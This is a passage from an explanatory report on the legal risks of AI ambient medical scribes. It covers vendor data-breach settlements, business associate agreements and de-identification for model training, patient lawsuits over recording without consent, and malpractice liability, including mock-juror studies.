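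The fourth case is the closest to an ambient scribe. Perry Johnson & Associates is a medical transcription company. Hackers stole files from it in 2023 that included clinical information from transcriptions, such as diagnoses, test results and medications. *Medical services company settles with 4 states over 2023 hack* (Smalley, 2026) reported that the hackers used an employee's login. The company did not require multifactor authentication, a second proof of identity such as a code sent to a phone. Its security software recorded the intrusion but did not alert the security staff.

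Perry Johnson learned of the theft on May 2, 2023, when the hackers demanded payment. IntelFusions' *Medical data breach hit 13.3M, states settle for $300K* (2026) reports that the company began telling its clients in July, and that the clients told patients between October 31, 2023, and February 2024. Under HIPAA, a client that heard on July 31, and had no reason to know sooner, had until September 29 to tell patients, so even the earliest letters would have been a month late. The first public count was about 8.95 million people, and the final count was more than 13.3 million. That could still be too low, because the companies never reviewed some of the files the hackers reached.

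In November 2026 Perry Johnson and four related companies settled with New York, Connecticut, Michigan and New Jersey. They will pay $300,000, including $100,000 to New York, and another $9.7 million if they fail to carry out the agreed security reforms, which include multifactor authentication, encryption and yearly risk assessments. The lawyer Stephen Breidenbach said the settlement makes the companies "address something that they should have addressed otherwise" (Ledda, 2026, *Company that failed to protect medical data agrees to $300,000 penalty*).

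### Payment per person

Dividing each payment by the number of people affected gives a rough way to compare the cases. Four smaller or older settlements help to show the range:

- Thomson Reuters' *OCR Resolution Agreement and Fact Sheet Address Liability of HIPAA Business Associates* covers a 2019 settlement with Medical Informatics Engineering, a medical-records company from which hackers took the PHI of about 3.5 million people.
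- OCR's 2020 settlement for $2.3 million was with CHSPSC, which provided services to the hospitals of a large chain.
- iHealth Solutions, a billing and coding company, left the records of 267 people on an open server, according to the Missouri Rural Health Information Center's *Business Associate Settlement to Office of Civil Rights (OCR)* (2023).
- Dissent (2023), in *NYS Secures $200,000 from Law Firm*, reported a New York settlement with Heidell, Pittoni, Murphy & Bach, a law firm that represented hospitals and held their patients' data.

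| Vendor and year announced | Settled with | People affected | Payment | Per person | Main failure alleged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholic Health Care Services, 2016 | OCR | 412 | $650,000 | $1,578 | Unprotected phone |
| Medical Informatics Engineering, 2019 | OCR | 3.5 million | $100,000 | 3 cents | Disclosure; risk analysis |
| CHSPSC, 2020 | OCR | Over 6 million | $2.3 million | 38 cents | Security failures |
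| Heidell, Pittoni, Murphy & Bach, 2023 | New York | 114,000 | $200,000 | $1.75 | Poor data security |
| MedEvolve, 2023 | OCR | 230,572 | $350,000 | $1.52 | Disclosure; no BAA with subcontractor; risk analysis |
| iHealth Solutions, 2023 | OCR | 267 | $75,000 | $281 | Open server |
| BST, 2025 | OCR | About 170,000 | $175,000 | $1.03 | Risk analysis |
| MMG Fusion, 2026 | OCR | 15 million | $10,000 | 0.07 cents | Disclosure; risk analysis; no notice to customers |
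| Consociate, 2026 | OCR | 136,539 | $225,000 | $1.65 | Risk analysis |
| Perry Johnson, 2026 | Four states | 13.3 million | $300,000 | 2 cents | Poor data security |

These figures reflect payments to governments, not to patients. If Perry Johnson has to pay the further $9.7 million, its figure will rise to 75 cents.

Payment per affected person falls steeply as breaches grow, partly because of how HIPAA penalties work. OCR penalizes violations, and a company that never did a risk analysis has broken the same requirement whether it holds 300 records or 3 million. The regulations also cap what OCR can charge in one year for repeated violations of the same provision, at $1.5 million before inflation. Since 2019, OCR has applied lower caps to companies that were less to blame.

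HHS does not seem to treat vendors more leniently than their customers for breaches of similar size. In April 2026, it announced the Consociate settlement alongside three with covered entities. Assured Imaging, a medical imaging company, paid $375,000 for a breach affecting 244,813 people, or $1.53 per person, close to Consociate's $1.65. A women's health network paid $8.42 per person and an employer's health plan paid $26.30, but their breaches were much smaller.

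Among the largest breaches, the vendor's ability to pay matters more. In 2020 a health insurer paid OCR $6.85 million for a breach affecting over 10.4 million people, or 66 cents per person, and another insurer paid about 55 cents per person the next year. MMG's breach was larger than either, but MMG paid OCR less than 0.2% of what either insurer paid.

MMG also paid less than some companies that harmed only one patient. *Record Access Remains an Issue* (Fisher, 2026) describes an August 2026 settlement in which Azul Vision, an eye care company, paid $50,000 for taking two years to give a patient their records.

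### Whether such payments deter

A vendor deciding how much to spend on security has to consider the likely payment and the chance of having to pay it, and both look small. Companies reported 66 large breaches in June 2026 alone, according to Rosanes. By comparison, OCR's total of ransomware cases rose from 15 in August 2025 to 21 in July 2026, when HHS (2026) announced a settlement with OSF Healthcare, an Illinois hospital system. These numbers do not give an enforcement rate, because not every breach involves ransomware or a violation. Fisher, a health lawyer, finds that OCR settlements have slowed significantly over the past year and a half.

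Cases also take years to settle. BST settled more than five and a half years after it found the ransomware, and MedEvolve almost five years after it found its open server. By then the managers who chose to save on security may have left, or the company may have a new owner, as MMG had.

Enforcement costs a vendor more than the payment, however. MMG has to complete a risk analysis that OCR accepts, rewrite its policies, train its staff and report to OCR for three years, which could easily cost more than $10,000. It may also lose customers because of the publicity. But as Breidenbach's remark about Perry Johnson suggests, these costs count for less as punishment, because the law already required most of the work and a vendor caught skipping it pays only a modest sum on top of doing it late.

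In the Perry Johnson settlement, the four states instead suspended $9.7 million. They collected little money up front but gave the companies a strong reason to finish the reforms, though the strength of that threat depends on the companies' ability to pay.

### When the vendor goes bankrupt

American Medical Collection Agency (AMCA) collected unpaid bills for Labcorp, one of the largest US medical testing companies, and for other health businesses. A breach discovered in 2019 exposed the data of more than 27.5 million people, including 10.2 million Labcorp patients. AMCA filed for bankruptcy. In 2021 it faced a $21 million penalty in a case brought by state attorneys general, but the penalty was suspended because of the bankruptcy (Smalley, 2026, *Labcorp to overhaul data security practices, pay $2.3 million fine*).

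The attorneys general then pursued AMCA's customer Labcorp, which settled with 44 of them (Maryland Attorney General, *Attorney General Brown Announces $2.3 Million Multistate Settlement with Labcorp*) in September 2026. Labcorp paid $2,287,455, or 22 cents for each of its affected patients, although the hackers had broken into AMCA's systems, not Labcorp's. The Wisconsin Department of Justice explained that companies may hire vendors freely, but "data security is a non-delegable duty," meaning that a company remains responsible for it even after hiring someone else to carry it out.

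This goes further than HIPAA, under which a signed BAA usually protects the customer of an independent vendor. Labcorp must now send vendors less data and keep a dedicated team that checks their compliance. It must also require debt collectors to undergo audits and keep its data separate from other clients' data, and have the right to end a contract if a collector does not comply. Because Labcorp settled, no court has ruled on whether state law imposed such a duty, and another company could contest it. Still, if a hospital's vendor cannot pay, regulators may turn to the hospital that chose it.

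The same breach reached some patients of Quest Diagnostics, another large testing company, through a vendor's vendor. Quest used Optum360 for billing, and Optum360 used AMCA to collect debts. Quest told investors in June 2019 that the breach might affect about 11.9 million of its patients. Few of them could have known that either company had their data. A patient whose visit recording leaked from a subcontractor of the model vendor would be just as far removed from the company that lost it.

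### Change Healthcare

The largest health data breach on record also began at a company that most patients had never heard of. Change Healthcare, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, passes insurance claims and payments between providers and insurers. HIPAA Journal reported that an intruder entered on February 17, 2024, through a remote access service without multifactor authentication, the weakness that later featured in the Perry Johnson case. Change found ransomware four days later. UnitedHealth paid a $22 million ransom to have the stolen data deleted, which is more than OCR's largest HIPAA settlement, $16 million from the insurer Anthem in 2018.

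UnitedHealth first estimated that the Change Healthcare data breach affected 100 million people, then raised its estimate to 190 million. TechTarget's *Change Healthcare data breach victim count rises to 193 million* gives a final figure of nearly 192.7 million, more than half the US population.

OCR opened an investigation within weeks of the attack but appears to have announced no settlement, fine or finding by early December 2026. We can infer little from this, since OCR took longer on BST's much smaller case and its six-year limit does not run out until early 2030. According to HIPAA Journal's summary of the opening letter, OCR described its interest in Change's partners as secondary and did not prioritize investigating hospitals and health plans. Hospitals affected by a vendor's breach therefore face a greater risk of legal action from state attorneys general, who did pursue Labcorp,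 and from their own patients than from OCR.

### Lawsuits by patients

Patients' own suits rest on state law, usually negligence, and are often class actions, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. Patients do not have to decide in advance whether the provider or the vendor was to blame. In a class action over stolen data at Allegheny Health, a Pennsylvania provider, patients sued both Allegheny and its information technology vendor. In August 2026 a federal judge allowed most of the claims against them to go forward, according to Law360's *Data Breach Case Against Allegheny Health Mostly Advances*. This early ruling does not establish that either company was at fault, but both must keep defending the case, and each may try to show that the other should have stopped the hacker.

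Regulators can also pursue both companies at once. Law360's *NY, Conn. Secure $2.7M Deal Over Health Network Data Breach* reports that a pediatric network and the company managing its information technology agreed to pay New York and Connecticut $2.7 million in a settlement. The states alleged that both had failed to take common security measures before a 2024 breach.

Class actions can cost far more than regulators' penalties. Labcorp has agreed to pay $35 million in a related class action (Eastwood, 2026, *Labcorp Data Breach Settlement Includes $100,000 For North Carolina*). That is about 15 times what the states obtained, or $3.43 for each affected Labcorp patient before lawyers' fees.

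However, the Supreme Court held in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) that people seeking damages in federal court need a concrete injury, and that the mere risk of future harm is generally not enough. A patient has a stronger case if a criminal has already misused the stolen records than if the patient knows only that a copy exists. A bankrupt vendor has little money to pay a class, so patients' lawyers have good reason to sue the hospital too.

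### No HIPAA case against an AI company so far

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public HIPAA settlement with, or fine against, an integrator or model vendor. No entry on HHS's list up to August 2025 identifies such a company, and neither do the 2026 HHS settlements described here, whose targets include a dental software company, a plan administrator and several health care providers. OCR does not publicize every investigation, so it could be investigating an AI company now.

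AI vendors have had breaches. Xsolis, a Tennessee company, sells hospitals AI software for checking whether a patient's care is necessary and meets insurers' criteria (utilization management). Rosanes reports that in January 2026 a phishing email gave an attacker access to Xsolis's network for four days and exposed about 1.4 million records. The breach was the largest of the 66 that companies reported in June. An employee at any billing company could have opened the same email, and OCR would presumably start by asking, as it did with BST and Consociate, whether the company had made a proper risk analysis.

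An AI company would have to answer that question for more places than a billing firm would. An AI scribe's risk analysis should cover the audio, the transcripts, the drafts and every supplier that receives them, and MedEvolve's settlement suggests that OCR would also ask for the BAA with each supplier. If OCR takes as long to settle with Xsolis as it did with MMG, about four and a half years from the intrusion, any settlement would come in mid-2030.

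## When a vendor keeps, trains on or shares patient data

Even without a hack, a vendor can misuse patient data by keeping transcripts longer than the hospital expects, training a model on them, or passing them to another company. Whether this violates HIPAA depends mostly on the vendor's business associate agreement (BAA), so the same act can be lawful for one vendor and a violation for another.

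### What a vendor may do for its own purposes

The regulations let a BAA permit two uses of PHI beyond the service the hospital is buying. One is data aggregation, or combining PHI from several hospitals to analyze their operations for them. The other is use for the vendor's own "proper management and administration" and its legal duties. OpenAI's standard BAA includes the second permission and also lets OpenAI disclose PHI for those purposes if the law requires the disclosure or the recipient promises to keep the data confidential.

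The regulations do not define "management and administration." Investigating an intrusion would presumably qualify. Training a product for sale to other customers is much harder to justify on that basis, although a vendor could argue that improving software is part of running a software company. OCR does not appear to have settled any case on this point. *Healthcare AI Deployment* (2026), an article from the law firm Morgan Lewis, advises against training general-purpose models on PHI and recommends generally limiting training to closed systems developed by or for the hospital. Selling PHI generally requires each patient's written authorization, even if the contract allows the sale.

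### How de-identification turns records into training material

A vendor can avoid the argument about training if its BAA lets it de-identify the data. HIPAA recognizes two methods. Under the "safe harbor" method, the vendor removes 18 kinds of identifier for the patient and the patient's relatives, employers and household members, including names, street addresses, phone numbers, record numbers and dates more exact than the year. It must also not know of any way to identify the patient from what remains. Under the "expert determination" method, a qualified expert concludes that the risk of identification is very small and documents the reasons.

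Removing identifiers from PHI is a use of PHI, so the vendor needs permission in the BAA. One sentence is enough to grant it, and Morgan Lewis reports that many BAAs with AI vendors now contain one. Once the vendor has de-identified the data, HIPAA no longer applies to it, and neither does the vendor's duty to return or destroy PHI when the contract ends. The vendor can then train on the data, sell it or keep it indefinitely unless another clause forbids this.

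Suppose the integrator de-identifies the transcript of the pregnant woman's visit by removing her name, the date and the name of her town. Her allergy, her account of the baby's movements and the doctor's questions remain, and a model that writes notes can learn from all of them. The audio is harder to de-identify because the 18 identifiers include voiceprints, and a recording of her voice may count as one. Speech also contains clues that software can miss, such as a remark that she is the only vet in the valley. Morgan Lewis warns that the risk of re-identification grows when companies combine large datasets.

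A hospital that wants to prevent such training has to explicitly restrict the use of de-identified data. Morgan Lewis, in its guidance on AI contracts, suggests limiting or prohibiting vendors' use of PHI, de-identified data, prompts and outputs to train or improve models, except where the contract expressly allows it. It also recommends that vendors document how they de-identify data.

Small practices may need help negotiating such terms. *Legal and Ethical Challenges in Integrating AI Into Clinical Practice* (Mostafapour, Fortier and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 46 requests for advice that Canadian physicians made to their legal defense association, 40 of them from family doctors. Some physicians asked who would own the data, how long a vendor would keep it and whether other companies could see it.

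### Permissions along the scribe chain

The integrator usually has the most useful training material: the audio, the transcript, the draft and often the doctor's corrections, which show where the draft went wrong. It can use all of this after removing the identifiers, but only if the hospital's BAA permits de-identification.

The integrator cannot pass on rights it lacks, so it has to check the model vendor's terms. OpenAI's BAA does not mention de-identification, but it permits OpenAI to use PHI in "exercising its rights" under the wider agreement and as the law otherwise allows. An integrator therefore has to read the general business terms too. For its ChatGPT for Healthcare product, OpenAI promises not to train on customers' data.

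The integrator can train a model itself on the vendor's computers. OpenAI's *HIPAA eligible products and functionality* lists fine-tuning, which adapts a general model using the customer's own examples, among the functions its BAA covers. An integrator could fine-tune a model on identifiable transcripts without breaking its contract with OpenAI, but it would still need the hospital's permission.

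Cloud hosts only need to store the data, and a host without the encryption key cannot train on it. The record-system company holds the finished note and the rest of the chart, so a de-identification clause in its contract could let it release far more about the woman than a similar clause would let the scribe company release.

OpenAI's BAA makes the customer, here the integrator, responsible for avoiding conflicts between its contracts. The integrator must comply with its own BAAs with hospitals and guarantee that it has obtained and documented any consents the service requires. Because the integrator never meets the patient, it will probably demand the same guarantee from the hospital, and the hospital will depend on the doctor to ask the patient for consent.

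### What the model vendors' terms cover

A vendor's BAA covers particular products in particular settings. OpenAI's covers ChatGPT for Healthcare, ChatGPT for Clinicians, certain enterprise and government versions, and its API with a setting called Modified Retention. A scribe company would normally use the API, which lets its own software call the model. OpenAI's BAA excludes some ChatGPT functions, including "improved memory," which draws on a user's past chats, and tasks that start automatically after an event in a connected app. These functions are off by default, and if an administrator turns them on, staff must not use them for PHI.

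Anthropic's BAA covers a "HIPAA-ready" version of its API and, once the customer activates the HIPAA settings, chat on its enterprise plan. It does not cover data sent to other companies through connectors, which link Anthropic's Claude models to services such as Gmail. Administrators can still enable connectors, so staff might assume that the BAA covers everything they can do on a HIPAA-ready account and send PHI through a connector.

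Vendors store prompts partly to detect abuse. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs from its API, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI reasonably needs them to prevent harm. Under zero data retention, which OpenAI has to approve for each customer, the logs exclude the customer's content. Some functions may still store data to work, for example when a customer uploads files for the model to consult later.

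Vendors used to require zero data retention for their BAAs. In 2024 Anthropic offered a BAA only to customers who qualified for zero data retention, and OpenAI's November 2024 BAA covered the API only when zero data retention was in place. By January 2026 OpenAI (2026) also accepted Modified Abuse Monitoring, a setting that also keeps customers' content out of the abuse logs, and allowed PHI in covered functions "even if data is retained."

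Anthropic now keeps data from its strongest models, such as Claude Fable 5, for 30 days on every platform as part of its safety work, according to its *Covered Models under a Business Associate Agreement (BAA)*. Customers with zero data retention cannot use those models unless Anthropic makes an exception. Keeping the data may help Anthropic catch misuse, but it also leaves another copy of the transcript that someone could steal. A hospital can no longer assume that a model vendor that has signed a BAA deletes everything immediately.

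| Service | Does the vendor's BAA cover it? | What the vendor keeps |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API, default settings | No | Abuse logs, which may include prompts and answers, for up to 30 days or sometimes longer |
| OpenAI API with Modified Retention | Yes, once signed | Data that particular functions store |
| Anthropic API, standard settings | No | Data under standard retention; 30 days for the strongest models |
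| Anthropic HIPAA-ready API | Yes, once signed | Data under standard retention; 30 days for the strongest models |
| Anthropic API with zero data retention | Yes, once signed | No prompts or answers; strongest models normally unavailable |

Google, Microsoft and Amazon also sell access to models through their clouds. Each signs BAAs with health care customers and publishes a list of covered services, so an integrator has to check that its chosen model service is on the list. Anthropic's BAA does not apply to services bought through another company's cloud, but Anthropic's general BAA page lists Claude in Microsoft Foundry, a Microsoft cloud service, as covered. An integrator using Claude in Foundry should get written confirmation of coverage and ask which company holds any prompts kept for 30 days, because that company is a business associate.

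A vendor that promises to delete data after 30 days may still have to keep it under a legal order. When The New York Times, which was suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, demanded that the company preserve users' data, OpenAI explained that API content leaves its logs after 30 days "unless we are legally required to retain them." A court cannot order a vendor to preserve a transcript it never stored, but then the patient cannot use it as evidence either.

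### Lawsuits over ambient recording

Patients have begun suing health systems over ambient scribes. At least four of the suits involve the vendor Abridge, though that may only reflect how widely health systems use its scribe.

Jose Saucedo sued Sharp HealthCare, a San Diego health system, in California state court in late November 2025, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use*. He says he learned that his July appointment had been recorded only when he read the notes. *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* (de Marco, 2025) reports that Saucedo alleges Abridge automatically inserted statements that patients "were advised" of the recording and "consented." If so, the software falsely documented the consent that would have made the recording lawful.

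Saucedo also says that Sharp apologized and told him the recording could remain on the vendor's servers for about a month. According to his complaint, more than 100,000 patients were recorded. He wants damages, corrected records and an order stopping Sharp from using the tool without proper consent. Sharp said that safety and privacy were its "top priorities" and that it could not comment on a pending case, according to ArcaMax.

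Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, describes a similar California case, *Stewart v. Kurien*. The patients in both cases rely on the California Invasion of Privacy Act, the state's Confidentiality of Medical Information Act, and claims of intrusion and emotional distress.

In April 2026 three patients sued Sutter Health and two organizations in the MemorialCare system in federal court in California. *Class Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), filed by the patients' lawyers at Potter Handy, alleges that clinicians used Abridge to record visits without clear notice and sent the audio to outside servers. The patients bring claims under California law and a federal wiretap claim. They also allege that people may have reviewed or accessed recordings for purposes including "model improvement," but only "upon information and belief," which means they do not claim to know it firsthand. The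 law firm Alston & Bird calls the suit a possible sign of growing legal risk for health systems and says patient consent is one way to reduce it.

In November 2026, *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (O'Brien, 2026) reported a Pennsylvania class action over the use of Abridge at Allegheny Health Network, separate from the suit over data stolen from Allegheny. The network belongs to Highmark Health, which also owns an insurer. Abridge (2025) announced that it was also working with Highmark on prior authorization (the insurer's advance approval of a treatment) during the patient's visit. Working for the hospitals does not automatically entitle a vendor to use recordings for the insurer, so a patient in that network has reason to ask which company Abridge is working for during her visit.

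The most recent case is against Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio. On November 27, 2026, WHIO's *Dayton Children’s Hospital faces lawsuit over AI recording tool* (2026) reported that a mother, suing as Jane Doe, had filed a complaint in federal court. She says nobody told her family that Abridge's AI tool was recording her children's visits. *Children’s hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* (Van Alstin, 2026) reports that the children's care included mental health services and that Doe alleges Abridge used recordings to improve its products. She wants damages and an order barring the hospital from using the tool.

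Dayton Children's told Van Alstin that it uses "secure, HIPAA-compliant" technology and strongly disputes the allegations. The hospital had publicly announced its use of Abridge, but a parent could easily miss an announcement, and it would not show that she agreed to a recording. Doe may also have to prove that the scribe was running at her children's visits. She alleges that all the hospital's clinics had adopted it by May 2025, but according to a local report from about that time, roughly a quarter of providers were using it.

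The patients in the Sharp, Sutter and Dayton cases sued the health systems and did not name Abridge. A health system is the easier target because it owes the patient confidentiality and controls whether clinicians ask for consent. The California plaintiffs also listed "Does 1-100," placeholders that allow them to add defendants later. Outside health care, people have sued the vendors of recording software directly. Frankfurt Kurnit's *AI recording notetaking tools trigger wave of lawsuits* describes a United Airlines customer who sued Cresta, whose software allegedly recorded and analyzed her calls. Ruehr's *10 Ways To Avoid Privacy Risks Revealed In AI Notetaker Suits* reports that users of the transcription service Otter.ai claim it trained its tool on their conversations.

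### What patients can recover under state law

Patients cannot sue under HIPAA, but they may be able to sue under state law. HIPAA lets a hospital share PHI with a business associate for ordinary operations without asking the patient, so a hospital can comply with HIPAA and still violate a state law that requires consent to recording. Some of these laws let patients collect fixed sums, called statutory damages, without proving a financial loss.

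| Law | Consent required | What a patient can claim | Main difficulty with a scribe |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Invasion of Privacy Act | Everyone in a confidential conversation | $5,000 per violation, or three times actual damages if greater | The hospital may show that the patient agreed |
| California Confidentiality of Medical Information Act | Patient's authorization to disclose identifiable records, with exceptions | $1,000 for a negligent release, plus actual damages | Exceptions for administrative services |
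| Federal Wiretap Act | Usually one participant | Up to $10,000 | The doctor's own consent may be enough |
| Pennsylvania wiretap law | Everyone in the conversation | At least $1,000 | The patient must give specifics |

If a court certified a class of 100,000 Sharp patients and awarded each one $5,000, the total would be $500 million, about 31 times OCR's largest HIPAA settlement. Class actions often settle for a small fraction of the maximum, but patient lawsuits are still a larger financial risk to a health system here than OCR enforcement.

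The California medical privacy claim has two weaknesses. The act allows providers to share records with companies that do medical data processing or other administrative work for them, and Sharp and Sutter could argue that writing notes is such work. This exception would help them much less if a vendor used identifiable recordings to build its own product. To recover the $1,000, patients may also have to show that an unauthorized person viewed their records. A California appeals court required this in *Sutter Health v. Superior Court* (2014), after a thief took a computer containing more than four million patients' records.

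Federal wiretap law generally allows a participant in a conversation, such as a doctor who switches on the scribe, to record it unless the purpose is to commit a crime or another legal wrong. Many states, including Ohio, have similar rules, so a wiretap claim against Dayton Children's would be harder to win than one against Sharp. However, in *Biddle v. Warren General Hospital* (1999), Ohio's supreme court allowed patients to sue a hospital that had given their information to a law firm without permission. It also held that an outside company can be liable for inducing such a disclosure. In principle, that reasoning could extend to a vendor that persuaded a hospital to hand over recordings for training.

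Pennsylvania requires everyone's consent, but courts there may expect details that patients do not have. Inside Class Actions' *Pennsylvania Court Dismisses WESCA Suit Alleging Use of Analytics Tools* (2026) describes a wiretap claim against Highlands Healthcare over tools that allegedly captured what patients typed into its website. A federal judge dismissed it for lack of specifics. A patient suing over an AI scribe can name the visit and the doctor but may be unable to obtain the recording. The American Medical Association's *Patients don't have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* describes a 2026 ruling in which a Washington judge treated the audio as administrative material, like a doctor's handwritten notes.

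As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether recording a visit with an ambient scribe without the patient's consent violates these laws. Patients would find it hardest to object to training on properly de-identified transcripts, since both HIPAA and California's medical privacy act protect only identifiable information. The pregnant woman might still sue over the original recording, but she would probably have no claim under either law over training on a properly de-identified transcript of it.

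## How malpractice law treats the clinician and the hospital

The patients suing over ambient recording do not claim that a faulty note injured them. The pregnant woman in the scribe example could, if a colleague of her doctor relied on the note, prescribed aspirin and set off a severe allergic reaction. She would sue for medical malpractice, most likely against the hospital and the doctor who signed the note.

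### What the patient has to prove

She would have to prove duty, breach, causation and harm. In an American malpractice trial, a jury usually decides whether she has done so, after hearing each side's expert witnesses.

A doctor's duty of reasonable care to a patient is rarely in dispute. It includes keeping an accurate record, because other clinicians will rely on the record. Wei, Verona and colleagues (2025) note in *Explainability matters* that an American doctor cannot remove this duty by contract. A warning in the hospital's paperwork that software drafts the notes would therefore not excuse the doctor.

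To prove breach, she must show that the doctor fell below the standard of care, meaning what a competent doctor in the same field would have done. The missing allergy does not prove this by itself. Her expert might testify that competent doctors check a draft against their memory of the visit, with particular care over allergies. The doctor's expert might answer that even good doctors in a busy clinic sometimes miss an omission.

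Causation depends on what would have happened if the note had been right. If the chart listed the allergy elsewhere, or if the colleague never opened the note, the omission may have made no difference. The doctor could also blame the colleague for not asking about allergies before prescribing. That would probably add a defendant without releasing the doctor, since anyone who signs a note can foresee that others will rely on it. Causation is often harder to prove when a tool delays a diagnosis, because the patient might have done badly anyway. Wei and colleagues report that many states let such patients recover damages for a lost chance of improvement.

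Finally, she must have been injured. If a pharmacist catches the mistake before she takes the aspirin, she has no malpractice claim, no matter how carelessly the doctor signed.

### What the signature does

None of these four elements depends on who built the faulty part. The speech model may have mistranscribed "allergic," the language model may have dropped the sentence, or the connector may have failed to copy it into the chart. Whichever part failed, the patient's claim against the doctor depends on what a careful doctor would have done with the draft. *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption* (2026) concludes from precedent that the clinician is responsible for finalizing what goes into the record.

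A doctor who signs a wrong note is not automatically liable, because negligence requires a lack of care. A doctor who read the draft properly and still missed an error has a defense. But the signature makes the doctor the easiest person to sue, because the patient knows the doctor's name and the signed note is in her chart. To blame a company further up the chain, the patient would have to find out which step failed, and there are no established standards for recording how an AI scribe produced a note. Wei and colleagues expect patients who cannot easily prove a software defect to seek compensation from the doctor or hospital instead.

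The doctor also has a weaker excuse with a scribe than with most other AI tools. The doctor in the example was in the room when the patient mentioned her allergy, whereas a radiologist may have no way of knowing why a program marked a scan as normal.

### When the tool is right and when it is wrong

A doctor follows an AI scribe by signing its draft unchanged and overrides it by editing the text, just as a doctor accepts or rejects a diagnostic tool's recommendation. In both cases, the court judges the doctor's decision, and the tool's accuracy matters less than one might expect.

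AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* describes an early legal analysis of eight scenarios. Its conclusion was that physicians would face liability only if they departed from the standard of care. The eight scenarios come from combining three questions: whether the tool was right, whether the doctor followed it, and whether it recommended standard care. Applying the rule gives these results:

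| Situation | Tool recommended standard care | Tool recommended something unusual |
|---|---|---|
| Tool right, doctor follows | No injury from the decision | No injury from the decision |
| Tool right, doctor overrides | Injury; doctor probably liable | Injury; doctor probably not liable |
| Tool wrong, doctor follows | Injury; doctor probably not liable | Injury; doctor probably liable |
| Tool wrong, doctor overrides | No injury from the decision | No injury from the decision |

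Suppose a tool correctly recommends an unusually high dose of a cancer drug, but the doctor gives the usual dose and the patient does worse than she might have. The doctor has a good defense because the usual dose is standard care. If the tool is wrong and the doctor gives the high dose, the patient has a strong claim because the doctor departed from ordinary practice on the tool's advice.

The case where the scribe omits an allergy belongs in the third row. Standard care was to record the allergy, so a doctor who signs the draft unchanged has departed from standard care by following a wrong output. A doctor who deletes a correctly recorded allergy, perhaps after confusing two patients, belongs in the second row.

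The standard of care, which the table treats as fixed, can change as doctors adopt new tools. *Legal liability of physicians and new governance in the AI era* (Ueda, Ochiai and colleagues, 2026), which is mainly about Japanese law, suggests that using AI may eventually become the standard in some kinds of diagnosis. A doctor who did not use it could then be negligent for that reason. Ueda and colleagues expect doctors to need to diagnose competently without the AI and to judge when its output is unreliable.

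Wei and colleagues use a simple model to argue that fear of liability pushes doctors to agree with an opaque tool. A doctor who agrees with the tool pays nothing if it is right and only part of the loss if it is wrong, because the manufacturer may share it. A doctor who disagrees pays the whole loss if the tool was right. Agreeing is therefore the cheaper strategy whenever the tool's chance of being right is above *s*/(1 + *s*), where *s* is the doctor's share of the loss when both are wrong.

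For example, a doctor might bear half the loss from a $1 million injury if both the doctor and the tool were wrong, and all of it if only the doctor was wrong. Agreeing with the tool would then cost the doctor less on average whenever the tool was right more than one time in three. With a tool that is right 80% of the time, agreeing costs an average of $100,000 (20% of $500,000) and disagreeing costs $800,000 (80% of $1 million). Even if the doctor always bore the whole loss, agreeing would be cheaper with any tool that was right more than half the time.

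The model assumes the doctor has no information about whether the tool is right, but a doctor who has examined the patient usually does. If the examination suggests that the tool has only a 20% chance of being right, agreeing costs $400,000 on average and disagreeing costs $200,000, so disagreeing is now cheaper. The model also assumes that a doctor who wrongly disagrees is always liable. In law, a careful doctor with good reasons for disagreeing should not be liable, although jurors who know how the case ended may decide otherwise.

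### How mock jurors judged doctors

Several research teams have tested this by asking members of the public for a verdict in an invented malpractice case. In an early experiment, Kevin Tobia of Georgetown University and his colleagues showed each of 2,000 US adults one of four scenarios, according to HealthExec's *Liability for following AI treatment recommendations not so clear-cut*. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment with a new sample of US adults, 1,202 of whom passed the checks for inclusion (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026).

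Each participant read about Ella, a patient with ovarian cancer, whose doctor chose a chemotherapy dose after consulting the hospital's AI system. The dose harmed her. The AI recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor either accepted or rejected its advice. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision:

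| AI's advice | Doctor accepted | Doctor rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | 5.45 | 4.74 |
| Unusual dose | 5.16 | 5.03 |

Doctors received the highest ratings when they accepted standard advice and the lowest when they rejected it. When the advice was unusual, ratings for accepting and rejecting it were statistically equivalent, although the eight-scenario analysis implied that accepting it would be much riskier. The differences were modest, and all four averages were on the favorable side of the scale. The team also surveyed 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts appointed by the judge. These physicians also rated doctors who rejected standard advice lower (5.31) than those who accepted it (6.03).

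Radiologists appear to be in a worse legal position when they miss something that the AI found. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues published an experiment with more than 1,300 members of the public in *NEJM AI* in June 2025. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes its two cases. In one, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, the radiologist missed an abnormality in the chest, and the patient died after delayed treatment. The team randomly assigned participants to five versions. One did not involve AI. In the other four, the AI either had or had not found the abnormality, and some of these versions included the AI's error rates.

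In the brain case, just over 56% sided with the patient when the story did not mention AI, and 50% did when the AI had also missed the bleeding. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reported that the share rose to 72.9% when the AI had flagged the bleeding. In the chest case, where the missed abnormality was lung cancer, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had flagged it.

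Information about the AI's errors helped the radiologist. When the radiologist and the AI had both missed the bleeding, the share of participants who sided with the patient fell from half to one-third if they learned the AI's false omission rate (the share of scans the AI clears that are abnormal). Bernstein thinks people tend to assume AI "gets everything perfect" and sympathize more with doctors who contradict it once they know it makes mistakes.

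False alarms also matter, because a jury never sees the ones a radiologist correctly dismissed. Suppose a tool flags 100 scans and only ten show real bleeding. A radiologist who dismisses the 90 false alarms and one real bleed is right in 90 of 91 dismissals, but only the patient with the missed bleed will sue. Unless jurors learn how often the tool's warnings are false, they may see only a doctor who ignored a correct one.

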